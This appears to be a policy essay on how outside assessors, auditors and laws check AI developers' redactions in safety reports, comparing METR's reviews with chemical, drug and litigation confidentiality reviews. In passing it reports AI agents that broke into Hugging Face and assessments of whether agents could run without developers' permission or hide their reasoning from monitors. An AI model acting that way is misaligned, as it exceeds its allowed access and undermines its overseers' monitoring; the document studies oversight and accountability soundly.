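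METR also asked Anthropic to confirm or correct a list of assumptions, called an assurance checklist. One was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in ways that might teach it to hide its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reading the redacted passages wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because Anthropic hadn't known about it.

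METR had to take some of Anthropic's answers on trust. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It couldn't directly verify the estimates of computing power. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement, and changed nothing.

In February and March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged Anthropic's redactions on the same four criteria it had used in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives its findings on each:

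1. **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? It made five redactions and marked each with a footnote.
2. **Justification:** do the public reasons fit? Anthropic attributed four redactions to "intellectual property protection" and one to "public safety reasons". METR found the first label appropriate overall, although one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It would have added "operational security" to the reason for the fifth.
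3. **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's? METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would cost Anthropic something without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But Anthropic could have published some information from one of them at little cost.
4. **Materiality:** did the redactions matter to METR's disagreements with the report? METR said the redacted information had not had a large influence on its conclusions.

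METR therefore had some criticism of at least two of the five redactions, though it accepted the overall case for all of them. A judge who found part of a passage harmless could have ordered Anthropic to publish that part, but METR could only report the finding, and it didn't identify the passage.

A good assessor may find more wrong with the published argument than with the redactions. METR's more serious criticisms concerned text that anyone could read. For example, Anthropic relied partly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought that Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

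Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private. Some of its answers led METR to drop or soften a criticism. Another disclosed methodological problems in one of Anthropic's published sabotage tests. METR reported this in its review, but didn't examine whether Anthropic should have included each answer in its own report. The four criteria apply to what a developer writes down and then removes, so a developer can avoid them by never putting an awkward fact in the report.

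Anthropic had the right to veto this review but didn't use it, although METR did rephrase one minor criticism that would have revealed too much about how Anthropic trained the model. METR said it wanted future developers to be able to redact reviews but not veto them. Anthropic still had a veto over METR's first review of its August report.

### The Frontier Risk Report and its summary statement

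METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information about how it used and monitored the models.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report as a whole, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

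Near the top of the report, METR included a redaction summary statement, which is an assessor's published sentence on whether anything important to its conclusions is missing at the developer's request. METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This tells readers whether the redactions matter without revealing what was redacted. It is more useful to them than a redaction notice under SB 53 because the assessor has read the missing passages and didn't choose to remove them.

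But METR decided what counted as important, and called this a subjective judgement. It admitted that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not qualified its statement that nothing important was missing. The statement also depends on the question the assessor set out to answer. An assessor studying whether agents could escape control could truthfully make the same statement even if a company had redacted an alarming biological result. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report was more informative because it gave the number of redactions and Anthropic's reason for each.

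METR admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It had "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. It also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

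Leaving out a claim that is hard to defend and irrelevant is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to the public, because a reviewer with access to four companies is unusually well placed to say which of them monitors its agents worst. A regulator could act on such a comparison in private, but METR cannot make the worst company improve, so publishing the comparison would be its main way of applying pressure.

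Companies could also leave the project without anyone announcing it, if they did so before approving any non-public information for the report. The public therefore can't tell whether companies other than the four named took part and then left, perhaps after seeing a damaging draft. METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", though it stood by its conclusions.

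### Investigators inside OpenAI

METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI allowed a much narrower investigation.

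*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. One of the seven, whether the test's design contributed to the behaviour, was included at OpenAI's request. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI was conducting its own investigation of the incident.

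The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. During the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they noted in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which they already had. Complaining about the gaps helped, but OpenAI was free to ignore the complaint. The investigators couldn't query the research model behind most of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

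METR and Redwood took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others in curly brackets. Readers could then learn roughly what a model had written without OpenAI releasing the exact text, which competitors might learn from.

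The public report includes a statement summarising its redactions, much like the earlier one. But Wijk and colleagues also wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction. They changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI but, like METR in May, stood by their substantive conclusions.

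The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms, limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode, and given the investigators only a few days of access. The investigation officially covered June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the data came from July 7 or later, so the complaint about the single week is fair. OpenAI's own report covered the whole two months in less depth, and the investigators did not see it before publication or check its claims.

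Another project that summer gave outsiders more access but let them publish less. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each placed a researcher inside OpenAI to test its system for monitoring agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, using OpenAI devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They couldn't independently disclose what it redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers therefore can't know whether the summary omits anything important.

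In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the safety of AI models. It presented the agreements as the first phase of a programme of embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with continuing access. Apollo is to have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under Apollo's publication terms, quoted by the AI commentator Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

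Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These are the best publication terms of any OpenAI project described here, because they rule out embarrassment as a reason for redaction and let the assessor report a refusal.

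The access is less impressive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and can choose which staff the team can speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo by citing technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral critic, but Zvi also thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. He is still glad they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them.

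### A standard for audits

Each of these agreements had its own terms, so readers have to work out how much confidence each review deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four standard levels of assurance to replace these case-by-case terms. Several of its authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could get more work if developers adopted the proposal.

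The levels differ mainly in what the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internal workings, and gray-box access is in between. The costs in the table are loose estimates, and the last column shows the authors' view as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see | Estimated cost | Feasible when? |
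|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, and a little non-public information | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months or more | Gray-box access, unredacted safety documents, records of past incidents, and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, and any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
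| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, an auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and could discover that the company published only the favorable results. The third level should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. The fourth level is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company is trying to deceive them.

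METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report doesn't fully match any of these levels. METR read an unredacted safety document, as at the second level, but worked for only about three weeks and relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. A few weeks with the full text may be enough to establish that a developer's redactions are justified, but an auditor would need at least the second level to find out whether the developer left out a bad test result.

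Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, level and conclusions, and the auditor could attest that a summary published by the company was fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, an arbitrator, or eventually a body that sets standards for auditors, would settle it.

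Arbitration could make a large difference because it would let METR contest a redaction without putting its whole relationship with the developer at risk. Without an arbitrator, METR can only give in, complain in public or lose access, so its reluctance to contest redactions makes sense.

Under the proposal, auditors would also draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer refused to show its filter tests, for example, the auditor would count the refusal against it, much as a financial auditor may decline to endorse accounts without seeing the records behind them. The auditor would also have to name in the audit report anything they couldn't examine and explain why.

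Brundage and colleagues suggest making access safer for the developer by using methods that companies already use during mergers. A few people read the most sensitive material in an isolated "clean room" and take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. An auditor could similarly show a pathogen test only to its biologists and the details of the developer's computer security only to its security specialists.

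### What Illinois and California require

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) makes these companies hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says an auditor under the Illinois law must examine the developer's compliance and internal controls, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have technical expertise in frontier model safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the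 result.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the Illinois auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published material. The auditor will therefore have a legal right to information that METR gets only if the developer agrees. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes, so an auditor should be able to go back to earlier reports.

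The auditor's job, however, is to check whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit report must describe whether the developer complies and make recommendations. That doesn't appear to oblige the auditor to rule on each redaction. An auditor could reasonably treat an unjustified redaction in a published framework as a failure to comply, but could also check that the framework exists and that staff follow it without reviewing the redactions.

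After an audit, the developer has 30 days to post a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report online, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor may not give an opinion of the redactions, and if it does, the summary could easily leave it out. Illinois could fix both problems by requiring auditors to assess redactions on METR's four criteria and publish a redaction summary statement in their own words.

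In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 became law on September 9 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

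The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier version of SB 813, which covered audits of AI systems against state law and against an "advanced safety standard". A state agency would designate the verification organisations for their expertise. Both new laws seem mainly to cover who may audit and how, whereas Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor and show it the full text.

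Neither California law appears to require auditors to check redactions specifically. An audit of compliance with SB 53 should still cover them, because SB 53 restricts what developers may redact. An auditor who certified compliance without reading the redacted passages would be taking the developer's word on one of the law's main requirements.

### Why a third party may be the best reader

Specialist assessors already know how to read these evaluations. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, it could draw on its own measurements of several Claude models and on preliminary results from tests it hadn't yet published. A judge would need to find an expert to do this, and a regulator would need to hire and keep one, often while competing with AI companies' salaries. Like a regulator, an assessor that works with several developers can compare their methods.

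A third party can work quickly too. METR sent Anthropic its first review of the Opus 4.6 report two weeks after receiving the draft, and Anthropic revised the report in response within another week. But METR's reviews tend to come after a model is in use. METR's confidence about Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident.

The most distinctive advantage of a third-party assessor is that it can publish a verdict on withheld material without revealing it. A regulator could do this too, but it may have to limit what it says to avoid prejudicing an investigation, and a judge's ruling concerns the case before the court. An assessor can write that it has read five missing passages, that the developer had sound reasons for removing them, and that the passages didn't change its conclusions. Customers and legislators who trust the assessor learn a lot from such a statement,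 and it reveals almost nothing to competitors or attackers.

An assessor's findings can hurt the developer as well as help it. If an assessor writes that the withheld material makes the risk look worse, the developer comes under pressure to explain, even though the public still hasn't read the material. A developer that expects this may publish the material itself, particularly if the assessor's description sounds worse than the text.

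Third-party review also needs no new law and is inexpensive for the companies involved. A first-level audit at $600,000, the top of the estimated range, would cost at most 0.12% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer under SB 53. A developer may also be more candid with an assessor than with an opponent in court or an agency that can fine it. Anthropic told METR about the flaws in its own sabotage test, but it might have been slower to volunteer them to someone suing it.

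### Access by consent

One objection to third-party review is that developers can refuse it. Those with the worst results have the most reason to refuse, so the companies that agree may be the ones that need review least. A developer can also accept a review but exclude the awkward questions, as OpenAI did with the effectiveness of its safeguards.

The need for a developer's consent affects a review even after the developer has given it. METR has publicly admitted that its need for continued access influenced which redactions it contested. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell from the admission which redactions it would have contested if it hadn't needed future access.

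Supporters of voluntary review can reply that customers, insurers and investors will want to know why a developer refuses assessors once several others have accepted them. This pressure works only if people can see the refusal, so letting companies withdraw without an announcement undermines it. If METR runs the exercise again, naming every company that starts would probably improve it more than getting better access to the models would, although some companies might then never start.

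Developers also have their own reasons to keep agreeing to third-party review. After months of public criticism, OpenAI gave Apollo better publication terms in November than it had given METR and Redwood for the monitoring project in the summer. But a company can withdraw terms it granted under pressure once the pressure eases, and control over assessors' texts was still in dispute in October 2026.

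A developer can't refuse an audit under a law like Illinois's, but it still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Researchers have also run experiments on how auditors' pay affects their findings. METR avoids part of this problem by taking no payment for its independent assessments, but it depends on the companies for access, whereas an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to it.

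### The six passages before an assessor

Suppose the hypothetical developer asks an assessor to review its full evaluation on terms like those of METR's Opus 4.6 review. The table shows the most likely results.

| Withheld passage | Would the assessor read it? | What could the assessor tell the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biological result | Yes, if it has qualified biologists | The redaction is justified, and the model can help with difficult laboratory work |
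| Training method | Probably | The passage is a genuine trade secret and barely affects the risk |
| Poor score on a safeguard test | Yes | The missing result is important, and the filter is less reliable than readers might assume |
| Share of internal use monitored | Yes | The developer should monitor much more, and perhaps the figure itself |
| Lawyer's memo | No, because sharing it could waive the privilege | Nothing about its contents |
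| Customer's name | Probably not | The name isn't needed to understand the incident |

The Opus 4.6 review includes a figure similar to the invented developer's monitored share. In it, METR suggested that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%. Anthropic reviewed that text before publication and left the figure in. The invented developer would therefore have trouble arguing that its 40% is unsafe to publish, although such a figure might help an intruder more at one company than at another.

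The contract would determine how much the public learned about the safeguard score. Under the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, the developer could redact the score, but the assessor's summary statement would have to include a warning that something important was missing. Under Apollo's terms, the developer could request the redaction only by claiming that the score was confidential, not merely because it was bad, and the assessor could explain how the omission affected its conclusions. Under the terms of the summer monitoring project, the assessor could tell the developer to fix the filter but couldn't independently reveal that a result was missing.

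## How often confidentiality claims fail when someone checks

Outside review is worth the expense and the added risk of leaks only if reviewers find redactions that shouldn't be there. The more of developers' confidentiality claims would fail a check, the more the public gains from review, because self-classification is then hiding more information without good reason.

Too few confidentiality claims by AI developers have been checked to show how often they fail. METR broadly accepted Anthropic's redactions in the reports it reviewed, but the judge in *Bartz*, a case involving the same developer, complained of an epidemic of oversealing. Regulators of chemicals and medicines have checked far more claims, and a lawsuit over a painkiller shows how much the result can depend on how the reviewer checks them.

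### Chemical companies and the EPA

Companies that make or import chemicals in the United States must give the EPA information about them, and can mark parts of it as confidential. Since June 2016, the Toxic Substances Control Act has required the agency to check many of these claims even if no one challenges them. The company must justify its claim in writing. Broadly, it must have kept the information secret and have a reasonable basis for concluding that disclosure would be likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position.

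The EPA must review claims that the identity of a chemical on the market is secret, plus a representative sample of at least 25% of the other claims that need a justification. It is supposed to rule within 90 days. If it denies a claim, it gives written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal court. The company gets at least 30 days' notice before the agency discloses anything, according to Mondaq's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*.

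EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received up to April 1, 2025. The agency had ruled on 10,693 of them and denied at least part of the company's claim in 39%. It approved everything it reviewed in 6,483 cases (61%), denied everything in 3,042 (28%), and approved some and denied some in 1,168 (11%). More than 7,000 cases were still waiting, which suggests that the 90-day deadline doesn't reliably indicate how long a review takes.

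The 39% is an average over periods with very different rates. The Environmental Defense Fund analysed an early list of 667 rulings and found that the EPA had approved 91.3% of the claims in full, so companies lost at least part of a claim in fewer than 9% of them. Subtracting the EPA's figures up to October 1, 2024 from its April 2025 edition leaves 464 more recent rulings, and companies lost at least part of a claim in 314 of those, or 68%.

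It is hard to say why the share rose so much. Companies may have started making weaker claims, the EPA may have become stricter, or the latest batch may have been unusual. Part of the rise could also come from a change in how the agency counts cases. Since August 2021 it has counted most submissions about several chemicals as several cases, so one badly justified submission can now produce several denials. The EPA also sometimes corrects its old figures. But a failure rate that can go from 9% to 68% under the same law depends on much more than how honest companies are.

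Outsiders have struggled to judge whether the early approvals were too generous. For 608 of them, the EPA gave the same explanation, that the submission met the legal requirements and the company had adequately supported its claims. EDF complained that, except for claims about a chemical's identity, readers couldn't tell what kind of information the agency had reviewed. A regulator can check thousands of claims and still give the public little reason to trust its conclusions. EDF later sued, and a court ordered the EPA to produce about 84 unredacted notices about new chemicals by March 2026, under a protective order.

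### Drug companies and the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, publishes clinical reports that companies submit when they want to sell a drug or extend its use. Under its Policy 0070, a company proposes redactions and justifies each commercial redaction in a table. The agency then accepts or rejects each proposal. Information counts as commercially confidential only if it is not already public and disclosing it could undermine the company's legitimate economic interest.

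EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the policy's first year, when the agency published the reports from 54 applications, totaling 1.3 million pages. Companies proposed 454 commercial redactions, and EMA rejected 345 (76%).

EMA's most common reason for rejecting a redaction, given for 216 of them, was that the company hadn't justified its claim well enough. Some of those passages may have been real secrets that the company justified poorly. But EMA rejected 172 redactions because the information was already public, and a better justification wouldn't have changed that. Those 172 were 38% of all the redactions companies proposed, which is a reasonable minimum for how much they overclaimed. EMA could give more than one reason for a rejection, so the categories overlap. It concluded that companies weren't routinely checking whether information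 was public before claiming it was confidential.

The 109 redactions that EMA accepted covered the kinds of information one would expect to be trade secrets. The largest group, 39 redactions, concerned the exact composition of a product. Another 24 concerned laboratory methods, 18 concerned future development plans, and 11 concerned contracts with suppliers.

Companies proposed no commercial redactions in 96% of the documents, so the 76% rejection rate comes from the other 4%. The final versions had commercial redactions on only 134 pages. The rate also falls if we count larger units. EMA rejected every proposed commercial redaction in 67% of the documents that had any, but in only 32% of the applications that had any (9 of 28). That is close to the 28% of cases in which the EPA denied everything. The two agencies' records may therefore be more alike than the 39% and 76% rates suggest, though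 an EPA case is usually much smaller than an application to sell a drug.

Companies also redacted the reports to protect patients' privacy, and had more discretion over these redactions. EMA issued guidance, but each company chose its own anonymisation method and was responsible for making sure nobody could identify patients. In 27 of the 54 applications, the company removed all of the case narratives, which describe what happened to individual patients. Another 11 applications kept part of the narratives, and the other 16 had no narratives or no information that could identify a patient.

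This was often justified, especially for rare diseases, where a few details can identify someone. But EMA warned that removing entire narratives makes the reports less useful for further research. So strict checks on one ground for secrecy don't guarantee a full document if the company can remove far more on another.

By 2022 companies were proposing fewer commercial redactions. In *Transparency*, a presentation for EMA, Quigley (2023) counted 46 applications for Covid-19 products published in 2022. Companies had proposed commercial redactions in only seven, compared with 28 of 54 in the first year, and EMA accepted some in three of the seven. Companies may have learned from earlier rejections which redactions weren't worth proposing. But these were different products, submitted during a pandemic, when companies had other reasons to be open, so the comparison can't show that EMA's review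 caused the fall.

### Merck's privilege claims over Vioxx

Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Thousands of people sued. Merck gave the plaintiffs more than two million documents but withheld about 30,000 (nearly 500,000 pages) as privileged. To claim privilege for a document, Merck had to show that the document's primary purpose was to get or give legal advice.

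The judge, Eldon Fallon, first tried to read everything himself. Merck delivered 81 boxes of documents in no logical order, and he worked through them on evenings and weekends. He found only 491 documents privileged, according to *Court's In Camera Privilege Review Found Only 491 Documents Privileged* (2006), and so rejected more than 98% of Merck's claims.

An appeals court found Fallon's process inadequate, without deciding whether any particular ruling was wrong, and suggested that he start again with a sample. Paul Rice, the law professor who later served as special master in the case, describes one of the problems in *Managing the Unmanageable* (2009). Fallon had come across the same documents several times in different contexts and had sometimes ruled on them differently, and nobody had compared his rulings to catch the contradictions. Rice thought anyone reading so many documents would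 make this mistake, and that a special master with paralegals could have corrected it before issuing the rulings.

The second review was much more careful. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Vioxx* (2007) describes how it worked:

1. Merck chose about 2,000 documents that it considered representative, and the plaintiffs added about 600 that they wanted for upcoming depositions.
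2. Rice read them and issued tentative rulings. A second lawyer checked these, and paralegals looked for inconsistencies.
3. Merck had a week or two to object and explain its claims.
4. Rice read the disputed documents again and made his recommendations.
5. Fallon reviewed the recommendations that Merck still disputed, and changed some of them.

Merck initially filed no evidence for its individual claims. Once it explained what the documents were for, Rice changed many of his tentative denials. He wrote that the sampling would probably have been unnecessary if Merck had given Fallon the same explanations in 2006. Fallon's 98% rejection rate was therefore partly due to Merck's failure to explain its claims.

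Fallon sometimes accepted an explanation that Rice had not. In *Chart III* (2007), one of the court's lists of rulings, he upheld Merck's claim over a report because the company had since shown that a lawyer supervising an investigation had asked for it. But in *Chart I* (2007), he agreed with Rice that one set of a lawyer's edits wasn't privileged, and added that the edits were mostly stylistic.

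Other claims were too broad. Merck withheld a whole chain of emails that its privilege log described as a request for legal advice about an article. According to *Special Master Recommended Ruling* (2007), which lists Rice's recommendations on the plaintiffs' documents, he refused to protect the first message because Merck had sent it to many people for review and not mainly to get legal advice. Rice also gives the example of a message asking a lawyer whether sweatbands, water bottles and towels were suitable gifts for a conference.

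Merck's broadest argument was that, because drug companies are heavily regulated, nearly everything its lawyers reviewed was legal work. Rice rejected this argument because accepting it would have hidden most of the industry's internal communications. AI companies aren't as heavily regulated, but a developer whose lawyers edit every safety evaluation could easily make the same argument. Under Rice's approach, the developer would have to show that the lawyers were giving legal advice on each document, not just improving the prose or softening the scientific findings.

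The court reported the results of the second review document by document, so there is no single failure rate to compare with Fallon's 98%. Even though Fallon was an experienced judge with no stake in the outcome and read every document, we can't treat his rejection rate as the share of claims that were wrong.

Rice's review of roughly 2,500 documents took about three months and cost more than $400,000, or about $160 per document, which the two sides split. Fallon told them to apply the sample rulings to the remaining documents. He said that, if needed, he would ask Rice to check a random sample of what Merck still withheld. If Merck hadn't applied the rulings in good faith, Rice would review every remaining document and Merck might have to pay for all of it. A state could use a similar threat to keep down the cost of checking AI developers' redactions.

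### The results compared

The table counts a claim as rejected if the reviewer refused it in whole or in part, except for EMA, which accepted or rejected each proposed redaction.

| Who checked | What they checked | Standard | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2016–2025 | 10,693 cases, about chemicals' identities and other business information | Secret, and disclosure likely to cause substantial competitive harm | 39% (28% in full, 11% in part) |
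| EMA, 2016–2017 | All 454 commercial redactions proposed in the clinical reports it published | Not public, and disclosure may undermine a legitimate economic interest | 76% |
| Judge Fallon, 2006 | About 30,000 documents | Primary purpose was legal advice | More than 98%, in a review that an appeals court found inadequate |
| Paul Rice, then Judge Fallon, 2007 | About 2,600 documents chosen by the two sides | Primary purpose was legal advice | No overall rate |

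If AI developers resembled the chemical and drug companies, a reviewer would reject a substantial minority of their redactions, and perhaps most. Those companies' record is strong evidence against assuming that a company's claims are sound because it has expert lawyers or faces penalties for false claims. AI developers in California can expect far less scrutiny than the drug companies, which knew that EMA would read every commercial redaction they proposed and still claimed that public information was confidential.

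### Reasons to distrust the rates

Failure rates depend heavily on which claims are reviewed. The EPA and EMA figures are fairly good in this respect because neither agency looked only at suspicious claims. The EPA must by law review most claims about chemicals' identities and a representative sample of many others, and EMA reviewed every commercial redaction in the reports it published.

EFPIA, a European trade association for drug companies, suggested that EMA review commercial redactions only when someone asked for the document. This would have saved the agency a lot of work, but people are more likely to ask for documents about controversial drugs, so the rejection rate would no longer have been a good measure of companies' claims in general. Similarly, if a state attorney general reviewed only the AI developers' redactions that employees had complained about, the rejection rate could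 be very high even if most redactions were justified.

The EPA's rate also leaves out the claims that were probably strongest. The law doesn't require companies to justify claims for some kinds of information, and in 4,006 cases the EPA found that all the claims were exempt. If those cases were included and all the claims in them were sound, companies would have lost something in about 29% of cases instead of 39%.

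Counting withdrawn claims could raise the rate instead. Companies withdrew all their claims in 573 cases before the EPA ruled. If the agency would have denied every one, the share would rise from 39% to 42%. But a company may also withdraw a good claim because defending it isn't worth the trouble. The effect is small here but could be much larger elsewhere. Rice says that the number of privilege claims always fell significantly after he explained the rules to the lawyers, though he had some incentive to believe that his lectures worked. If lawyers drop their worst claims after hearing the rules, a rejection rate calculated at the end will make them look more careful than they were.

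A company can avoid having a confidentiality claim rejected by never writing the information down. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*, an official at the drug company Janssen advised others to leave confidential information out of clinical reports where they could. That may be harmless if the report doesn't need the information, but no rejection rate can measure what readers have lost this way.

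The failure rate also depends on the reviewer's attitude. According to its *Clinical data publication*, EMA starts from the view that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential. A company has to overcome that view, so EMA probably rejects some claims that a more sympathetic reviewer would accept. METR depends on developers for access, so it might accept some claims that it should reject. The two could easily report different failure rates for the same document.

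We can't tell from these reviews which of them was right, because we don't know which claims were justified. Having two reviewers read the same passages separately would at least show how often they disagree. If they disagreed on a third of the passages, a rejection rate of 40% would depend as much on the choice of reviewer as on the developer.

### Why an AI evaluation is harder to judge

A claim that a chemical's name is secret concerns one fact. An official can search patents, catalogues and scientific papers for the name, and the claim fails if any of them links it to the company's product. The official may still have to judge how much disclosure would help a competitor, but knows what would be disclosed.

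In an AI safety evaluation, by contrast, two ordinary passages in different chapters may together reveal a weakness, so a reviewer needs the expertise to connect them. EMA's reviewers also need expertise to judge whether information is innovative, and they rejected 61 proposed redactions partly because it was not. But drug companies have been filing similar reports for decades, whereas AI developers are still inventing their tests.

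The EPA and EMA reviews also dealt with commercial secrets, and the Vioxx review with legal advice, so none of them shows how often companies wrongly claim that information is too dangerous to publish. Someone reviewing a pathogen protocol has to predict what a malicious reader could do with it, and may never find out whether the prediction was right.

Wrongly publishing a dangerous biology protocol could lead to deaths, so a sensible reviewer would accept doubtful confidentiality claims about biology more readily than the European Medicines Agency accepts them about drugs. A low rejection rate for the biology claims therefore wouldn't prove that the developer had been careful.

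AI secrets can also go out of date much sooner than chemical ones. Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound Q2 2026* (2026) notes that most confidentiality claims under the chemicals law last ten years and that the first began to expire in June 2026. An AI developer may replace a model or a filter within months, so a reviewer who upholds a redaction could set a much earlier date to recheck it.

Some confidentiality claims by AI developers should still be easy to check. Even an official with little technical knowledge could find out whether a "secret" training method already appears in a published paper, or whether the company's own staff have described it at a conference. Half of the confidentiality claims that EMA rejected failed at least partly because the information was already public.

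EMA's decisions are also a rough guide to how a reviewer might treat the six withheld passages. The training method resembles the laboratory methods that EMA accepted as confidential, and the customer's name is somewhat like the supplier contracts. The filter's failure rate is more like a clinical trial result, because it measures how well the product does what the company says it does. EMA would generally refuse to treat such a result as a commercial secret, so the developer could defend withholding it only by its claim that publishing it would be dangerous.

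### The evidence that is missing for AI

Nobody has yet published a failure rate for AI developers' redactions based on a representative sample. METR's reviews come closest, but they are too small to show much. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR accepted the overall case for all five redactions. If 45% of redactions were unjustified, a random sample of five would still all pass about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). These five also weren't a random sample, since they came from one report by Anthropic, which had agreed to the review.

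A good study would sample redactions at random from several developers' reports, including developers that don't normally invite reviewers. With 100 redactions and a true failure rate of 40%, the estimate would usually be within about ten percentage points of the true rate, which is precise enough to tell whether bad claims are common or rare. The reviewers should record their decision before and after the developer explains itself, because the Vioxx case shows how much an explanation can change the decision. They should also separate claims about danger from claims about trade secrets, and rate how much each redacted passage matters to the risk, since one unnecessary redaction of a failed safeguard test would do more harm than ten unnecessary redactions of staff names.

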